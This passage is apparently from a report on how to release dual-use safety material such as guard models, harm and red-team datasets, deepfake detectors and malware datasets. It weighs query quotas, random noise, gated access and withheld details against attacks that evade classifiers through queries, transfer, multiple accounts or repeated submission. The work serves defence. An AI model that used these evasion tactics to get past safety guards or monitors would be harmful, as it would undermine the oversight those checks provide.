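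Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that this was, to the company's knowledge, the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run it permanently. The money matters because somebody has to judge applications for as long as the material is dangerous, which may be long after the researchers have changed jobs.

The patches have held up fairly well. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann et al., 2026) put four of the patched tools through a harder test. Two did well without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. The researchers expect sequence-based screening to fail eventually if design tools improve enough, so they want new methods that predict what a sequence does. As before,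 anyone who wants the data must apply through IBBIS.

Employees of companies that make or use screening software co-wrote the study, and its results identify the tools only by number. A DNA supplier choosing between them can't tell from the article which one needed the upgrade. Naming the tools might have guided attackers to suppliers with the weaker one, but it would also have put more pressure on its maker. MLCommons made a different compromise by naming the models and withholding the details.

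This case shows that coordinated disclosure can work even when the weakness is statistical and several products share it. It helped that there were few important software makers, they already knew one another through an industry consortium, and they could send updates to their customers. A company that runs its own classifier has most of these advantages, but the developer of an open guard model with thousands of unknown users has none of them.

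### What do conferences require?

Most people who publish harm datasets or attack tools have no organization like MLCommons or IBBIS to advise them. Many are academics, whose main formal prompt to consider misuse may be a conference checklist. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, asks authors whether their paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models "that have a high risk for misuse". They can answer yes, no or not applicable, and justify the answer in a sentence or two. The guidelines suggest usage rules, restricted access or safety filters.

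The conference rejects papers that omit the checklist, but under its instructions, a "no" or "not applicable" answer is generally not grounds for rejection. Reviewers see the answers and can object to them. The form doesn't require proof that a safeguard exists, and any promised screening of applicants would usually happen after the review.

Two papers that include the checklist show how much the answers can vary in quality. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) created about 7,200 prompts designed to draw harmful answers from language models. Their checklist answer says that users must accept a responsible-use policy and that the team has filtered out unsafe, highly sensitive or illegal content, and it refers readers to an appendix for these safeguards. The appendix says the team will review each application for access, but it doesn't mention filtering. Elsewhere in the checklist,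 they say they will release the full code and dataset on publication, without mentioning the restrictions.

The data may well have been filtered, but the paper doesn't describe any filtering. Readers therefore can't tell what, if anything, was removed, which matters because the collection's purpose is to provoke harmful answers.

In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) train one model to attack and another to resist, which produces a large archive of successful attacks. They release the defending model and the training code but withhold the attacking model. The public version of the archive keeps the general structure of the attacks but omits operational details. Anyone who wants the full version must agree not to misuse it.

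This plan separates the materials by risk, and the checklist answer matches the appendix. The agreement is its weakest part, because a malicious applicant can sign it as easily as an honest one. Yu and colleagues don't say who checks applicants' identities or what happens if someone breaks the agreement. The public training code may also help a skilled team build its own attacking model, although that would take more work than downloading one.

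A conference could improve these answers without becoming a regulator by asking authors to name the person or organisation that will handle requests, say how long the arrangement will last, and list what they removed. It could also check a sample of papers a year later to see whether the application form exists and whether anyone responds to applications.

### What may companies leave out of safety documents?

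The law now requires some AI companies to publish safety documents but lets them withhold parts. California's SB 53 allows large developers to redact their safety frameworks where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without defeating its purpose, and keep the full text for five years.

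The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed redactions on similar grounds and also to protect the privacy of employees and customers. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce the most serious risks. They can remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive business information, but they give the EU's AI Office fuller documents.

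These exceptions give a company good grounds for withholding a classifier's threshold or a working jailbreak. The exceptions for commercial information are harder to justify if a company uses them to withhold a guard's miss rate, which its customers need. California's requirement to describe redactions at least lets readers see that a figure is missing and ask why.

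## Which releases between open and closed work?

A developer can also release part of a classifier or dataset, or release it only to some people. Each of these measures has drawbacks for honest users. Researchers have tested few of them on guard models, and the best experiments use image classifiers instead.

### Vetted and limited queries

Gated access to a classifier usually means that the owner runs it and lets approved users submit content, as OpenAI does with its image classifier. Outsiders can't use the classifier to test whether their content would be detected. Approved users can test only as many items as their quota allows, and the owner can close their accounts. Honest users also have to apply and then depend on the owner for access.

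A quota only helps if it is smaller than the number of queries an attack needs. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) tested a standard attack on an image classifier that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The attacker could see the classifier's scores and make tiny changes to the pixels. The classifier's accuracy fell from 96.3% without an attack to 36.6% when the attacker had 100 queries per picture, and to 0.2% with 1,000. A quota of 100 would have left most of the pictures exposed, but it would have seriously hindered the spam attacks described earlier, which typically took thousands of queries.

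Owners who set query quotas also need to vet applicants. If each account gets 100 queries a day, an attack that takes 9,000 queries would take 90 days with one account but only a day with 90 accounts. Opening 90 accounts is easy if the owner asks only for an email address, and much harder if each applicant has to belong to a known organisation.

### Delayed and coarse answers

An owner can also hide the classifier's scores and return only a pass or a block. This gives attackers less information, but it prevents honest developers from setting their own thresholds. Against the toy spam filter, the spammer needed only slightly more probes with verdicts than with scores, which suggests that hiding scores may not add much protection.

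Delaying a classifier's decisions slows an attacker who has to see one decision before choosing the next query. With a day's delay, 200 such queries take 200 days. But harmful content stays up in the meantime. One of the fictional attackers in the deepfake paper by Leibowicz and colleagues is a teenager who fakes videos of his schoolmates and doesn't mind if a platform removes them after a few hours. Delay is no use for a chatbot's dangerous answers, because the user reads them before the decision arrives.

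Vague explanations also have a drawback. Leibowicz and colleagues note that people may be less inclined to believe a video is fake if nobody will explain how the detector identified it.

### Publishing the design and training in private

A developer can publish a classifier's design and let each operator train a private version. Attackers then have to practise on a similar model because they don't have the exact one. However, operators don't get a tool that works as soon as they download it, and they need good training data of their own.

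A small platform that trains a private classifier on whatever data it can find may end up with one that hardly works. In Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, teams built detectors using videos that Facebook had filmed and altered. The detector that ranked first on Facebook's own videos classified about 83% of them correctly, but only about 57% of videos from real users, where guessing would get 50%.

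Sitawarin and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether private training reduces transfer. They combined 24 public image classifiers with 11 attack methods, giving 264 ways to alter pictures without querying the target. The table shows how often several private classifiers were right without an attack and under whichever of these attacks worked best.

| Private classifier | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under the best transferred attack |
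|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3% | 0% |
| Trained to resist attackers who have its weights | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Several models combined, by a method called DVERGE | 87.6% | 59.6% |
| Several models combined, by a method called TRS | 86.9% | 66.7% |
| Trained to resist attacks made on public models | 96.1% | 88.6% |

Keeping the weights of the ordinary classifier private gave no protection. This result looks very different from the low transfer Shi and colleagues found between image guards, but their attack wasn't designed to transfer, while many of these 264 attacks were.

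The last classifier in the table did much better because its developers prepared it for attacks built with public models, which attackers could download. They attacked four of these models and trained the private classifier to label the resulting pictures correctly. It then resisted the other 260 attacks almost as well as the four used in training. On ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, the same approach labeled 63% of pictures correctly under attack, compared with 36% for the best earlier method.

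The protection fails if attackers get better access. Attackers with the weights reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, and those with 1,000 queries per picture reduced it to 8.8%. Jian and colleagues likewise easily evaded privately trained moderators by querying them. Sitawarin and colleagues also assumed that attackers can't train a stand-in model of their own and will make only tiny changes to pixels.

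A platform could try the same thing with text by collecting rewordings that get past Llama Guard and other public guards, training its own guard on them, and keeping that guard private. There seems to be no published test of whether this reduces transfer. It might work less well for text than for pixels, because a classifier has to learn what one coded phrase means to recognise the next.

### Private policies and thresholds

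Publishing the weights while each operator keeps its policy and threshold private has the smallest downside of these measures. It makes attackers less certain which posts an operator will remove. Honest operators lose almost nothing, though their users may find it harder to learn why a post was removed.

Attackers can often evade a published classifier without knowing the exact threshold or policy a platform uses. If they think the threshold is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, they can keep altering a message on their own computer until it scores below 0.3. They can also test it against several plausible policies at once. Because they don't know the exact settings, they have to damage the message more than they otherwise would, which matters to a spammer with a sales pitch but perhaps not to someone who wants one answer from a chatbot. Operators who leave the threshold at its default value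 don't get even this protection.

### Combining public and private classifiers

Suppose a forum screens posts with a public guard, then runs a private guard on those that pass. An attacker can revise a message until it passes the public guard, but the private guard might still block, say, half of such messages. Adding the second guard may also block more innocent posts. If each guard wrongly flags 2% of innocent posts, together they could flag up to 4%, and raising the thresholds to reduce this would let more harmful posts through.

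The two combined systems in the table above are a reason not to expect too much from combining models. Their developers trained the component models to make different mistakes, yet both systems did slightly worse than a single model trained to resist direct attacks. On a harder image set with 100 categories, TRS did better than the single model under attack (39.1% versus 32.8%) but was less accurate when not under attack. Both systems combined only private models, so their results don't show what happens when an attacker has one of the components.

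The attack by McKenzie and colleagues on a chatbot with several safeguards is closer to the forum's situation. When they prepared the attack on a stand-in with different classifiers, it was less than half as successful as attacking the real system directly. A private second classifier should therefore help, particularly if it uses a different base model and different training data, but not with content that neither classifier has learned to recognise.

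### Random variation in decisions

An owner can add a little randomness to each input before classifying it, so that an attacker can't easily tell whether a small change helped. Sitawarin and colleagues tested this against the same query attack on small photographs.

| Classifier | Random noise | Normal accuracy | With 100 queries | With 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
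| Ordinary | Less | 92.0% | 71.0% | 53.2% |
| Ordinary | More | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| Trained against public models | None | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| Trained against public models | Less | 92.6% | 81.4% | 75.6% |
| Trained against public models | More | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

Randomness helped far more here than a quota did, and it worked best on the classifier that already resisted transfer. It also lowered normal accuracy by about four to seven percentage points, which is a lot for a system that handles millions of innocent posts.

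An attacker can respond to random variation in the verdicts by submitting each version several times and averaging the results, which takes more queries. Randomness can even help someone who only wants one success. If the classifier flags a particular post 80% of the time, a person who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of getting it through at least once. The owner can prevent this by giving identical posts the same verdict, but a trivially different copy would get a new random verdict. Users would also have good reason to complain if a platform removed one person's joke and left up a nearly identical one.

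### Terms of use and identity checks for datasets

Most gates on datasets and models are easy to pass. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), people often get access to gated models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models and datasets, just by agreeing to share their username and email address. *AUTALIC* (2024) describes a dataset of language that demeans autistic people. Its creators protected the dataset with a password and then published the password, which is there to keep out automated scrapers but won't keep out a person.

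*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviewed 13 collections of requests for malicious code, some of which include working malware, and found that none had a policy for taking material down. It also says that all 13 were openly available, but it describes one of them, MOCHA, as having gated test data and training data that researchers must request.

Training on MOCHA's 10,084 examples raised the rate at which models rejected malicious requests by up to 32.4% on tests from other sources. Honest users can't make this improvement if they are denied the dataset, as when a small developer's emailed request for access goes unanswered.

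A stronger gate would check who the applicant is. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes such checks for users who want an AI model's help with subjects like advanced virology. An outside company would verify the user's work email address and ask the institution to confirm the affiliation. The same checks could apply to people requesting a dataset. The proposal is untested, and Wybitul accepts that it would reduce privacy and exclude some legitimate users.

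### Do copies escape?

Gated access controls only who first downloads a dataset, not who receives copies later. Documented leaks of gated harm datasets are hard to find, which could mean that leaks are rare or that they go unreported. The best evidence about copies spreading beyond the publisher's control comes from face datasets, which raise concerns more about privacy than about dangerous knowledge.

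Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, followed two such datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, after their creators withdrew them in April 2019. The licence for MS-Celeb-1M prohibited redistribution, but two public archives still offered the full dataset, and five derived datasets still contained its images. In a sample of about a fifth of the papers citing MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives, researchers used these datasets 54 times in papers published in 2020, which suggests about 270 uses that year across all the citing papers.

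A dataset's terms of use can also be left out when people share models trained on it. Peng and colleagues found 21 online repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset whose licence allowed only non-commercial research. Only three repeated that restriction.

Use of a released dataset may eventually decline. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects on GitHub still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, though it relied on a Google search and may have missed some. A slow decline helps somewhat when the harm comes from continued use, but not when one reader of a dangerous document is enough to cause it.

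### Removing the dangerous details

A publisher can keep the structure of a harmful answer and remove the steps, quantities or code that would make it work. This withholds the instructions from attackers, but it also deprives defenders of examples of what their guards most need to catch. If every harmful example has an obvious gap where the details were, a guard may learn to recognise gaps instead of harmful content. Readers with some expertise, or a capable AI model, may also be able to fill in the missing details. Before publication, someone other than the person who removed the details should therefore test whether they can be restored.

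### Features in place of files

Malware researchers found a neater solution in *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), which provides measurements of 1.1 million Windows programs but not the programs themselves. The measurements, such as how often each byte value occurs in a file, can't infect a computer.

Safety was only one reason for this choice. Copyright prevented Anderson and Roth from sharing many of the harmless programs, and commercial malware services forbid customers from sharing files. Anderson and Roth did publish each file's hash, which lets researchers look for the original on sites that hold malware. Attackers can use the hashes the same way, but they already know where to find malware.

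Honest researchers lost more, because they couldn't test classifiers that read whole files, and they couldn't invent new measurements without getting the files elsewhere. EMBER was still a success. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) report in *EMBER2024* that other publications have cited EMBER more than 600 times. In a sample they sorted with an AI model's help, 36.2% of the papers were about defence and 18.1% about attack. The attack papers are mostly academic work, so these figures are weak evidence about criminals.

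The new version covers 3.2 million files. It still leaves out the files themselves, but it includes code that anyone with an access key can use to download them from VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. It also identifies 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. At least five products detected each of these files by the time Joyce and colleagues labelled it, so the list is less useful to an attacker than it would be if the products still missed them.

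People can practise evading detection even when the files are withheld, because the EMBER releases include trained classifiers. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), a study of malware altered to avoid detection, uses a classifier trained on EMBER data. A publisher who removes dangerous content from a dataset has to decide separately whether to release any classifier that comes with it.

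### Disabled samples

In 2020, the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs went further and released malware itself. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) describes their dataset, which contains measurements of nearly 20 million files and disabled copies of the 9.9 million malicious ones. The companies changed two fields in each copy so that Windows wouldn't run it.

This restored much of what EMBER's users had lost. Researchers could invent new measurements and test them on real malware. They still couldn't check those measurements for false alarms, because the companies withheld the harmless programs over intellectual property concerns. *Binary-30K* (2025) reused 365 of the malicious files in a dataset for studying programs without running them, where disabled copies are good enough.

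Disabling the malware files mainly prevents accidents. Sophos AI's *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* (2020) says that restoring them would take "knowledge, skill, and time", and concedes that a skilled attacker might learn from them. It argues that attackers have easier sources, that antivirus products would recognise most of the files, and that the servers controlling the malware had probably shut down. Sophos had an interest in defending its own release, but the argument is strong because it rests on how little the dataset gave attackers that they didn't already have.

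These ways of sharing malware data don't carry over easily to text. Malware does harm only when a computer runs it, so the files can be disabled before release. Harmful instructions can't be disabled in the same way, because someone can learn them just by reading. Numerical summaries of text could take the place of EMBER's measurements, but summaries detailed enough to train a good safety classifier might also reveal much of what the text says.

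### Public practice sets and hidden tests

A publisher can release some examples for practice and keep others for testing. This stops attackers and careless developers from training on the test, but honest developers have to submit their classifiers to the publisher and trust the results. The deepfake challenge shows why this is worth the trouble, because its ranking on Facebook's own videos was a poor guide for choosing a detector. The detector that came first in that ranking came 905th on videos from real users, and the one that came fourth rose to first.

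Running such tests fairly is harder than setting them up. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists independent evaluation without public test data as an unsolved problem. The test's owner has to limit repeat submissions, replace questions that leak and pay for the computing.

### "Goldilocks exposure"

Leibowicz and colleagues combine several of these measures in a proposal they call "goldilocks exposure", meaning neither too much nor too little. They think each use of a detector makes it less likely to work in future, at least against the most skilled attackers. But if developers share too little, fewer researchers will work on detection and most defenders will miss the latest advances.

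They would therefore give the strongest detectors to a small number of trusted organisations, to use on content that could affect millions of people. Weaker versions would be available as a monitored service with a limit on queries. Non-profit groups would vet local journalists and activists for access, and would lose their own access if they were careless. A journalist with a suspicious and potentially harmful video could pass it to someone with a better detector.

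One objection to restricted access is that unapproved people can still get in. Stray, Ovadya and colleagues point out in *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* (2021) that people can copy software and hack accounts. Leibowicz and colleagues imagine a government agent who steals a reporter's password and checks a planned fake against Google's detector. In their story, Google notices the sudden increase in traffic and locks the account, but an agent who checked two videos a week would probably go unnoticed. A stolen password is still less damaging than stolen weights, which the developer cannot revoke.

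The people who most need a detector may be the least likely to pass the vetting. Stray and colleagues say that marginalised groups tend to lack both forensic training and contacts at the organisations that have good tools. Leibowicz and colleagues accept that poorer countries could end up with little access.

Both groups suggest letting people without access send items to those who have it. This is a good idea, but it needs a lot of staff. If 200 local newsrooms each sent five videos a week and each video took half an hour to check, the work would occupy about a dozen full-time analysts.

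Releasing a weaker version also poses a technical problem, since attacks developed on it may transfer to the stronger detector. The weaker version would be safer to share if its developers built it separately, with different data.

The proposal suits investigators who examine a few important videos. A guard model can't be used that selectively, because it has to check every message. The nearest equivalent is to publish a general guard for everyday abuse and keep a separate guard private for the most dangerous subjects.

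### A worked decision for a small lab

Suppose a lab with five employees has trained a guard model that covers insults, fraud, self-harm and weapons. The lab also has 10,000 bare requests and 2,000 detailed harmful answers, and it wants to help small platforms.

**The guard.** The lab can reuse the invented miss rates from the break-even calculation, in which publication cut ordinary misses by eight percentage points and raised adaptive ones by 15. For everyday abuse, suppose 2% of attempts are adaptive and each adaptive miss does five times as much harm as an ordinary one:

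benefit = 0.08 × 0.98 ≈ 0.078

harm = 0.15 × 0.02 × 5 = 0.015

For weapons, suppose only 0.1% of attempts are adaptive but each miss does 1,000 times as much harm:

benefit = 0.08 × 0.999 ≈ 0.080

harm = 0.15 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 0.150

The lab should train a version of the guard without the weapons category and publish its weights. Before publishing them, it should check that nobody can get the model to reproduce the harmful answers it learned from. It should also encourage platforms to retrain the guard on posts that their own moderators have removed. If the lab can afford to run a service, it can offer the weapons classifier to vetted operators. Otherwise it should keep that classifier private.

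Attackers already have plenty of harmful requests on their own, so an application form would mostly inconvenience honest users. Experts should still read the requests about weapons and cyberattacks before release. Suppose they find 150 that give away a specific idea. The lab withholds these, keeps 2,000 of the rest, chosen at random, as a hidden test, and publishes the other 7,850 with a clear licence and a contact for removal requests. If a guard misses 10% of the hidden requests, the margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points, which is good enough to compare most guards.

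The lab shouldn't publish the 2,000 answers, and it probably shouldn't offer them to vetted applicants either. If 400 people applied and each check took 45 minutes, vetting them would take one employee about eight weeks. The lab can instead run other developers' safety classifiers on the answers and publish the miss rate for each type of harm, so that nobody else needs a copy.

Testing other people's guards doesn't help developers who want the answers as training data. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 answers contain technical details about weapons or working malware. The lab should keep those private, and delete them if it no longer needs them. It could offer the other 1,700 to an organisation that already vets applicants, as IBBIS does for the DNA-screening data. If no such organisation wants them, the lab should keep them and continue the testing.
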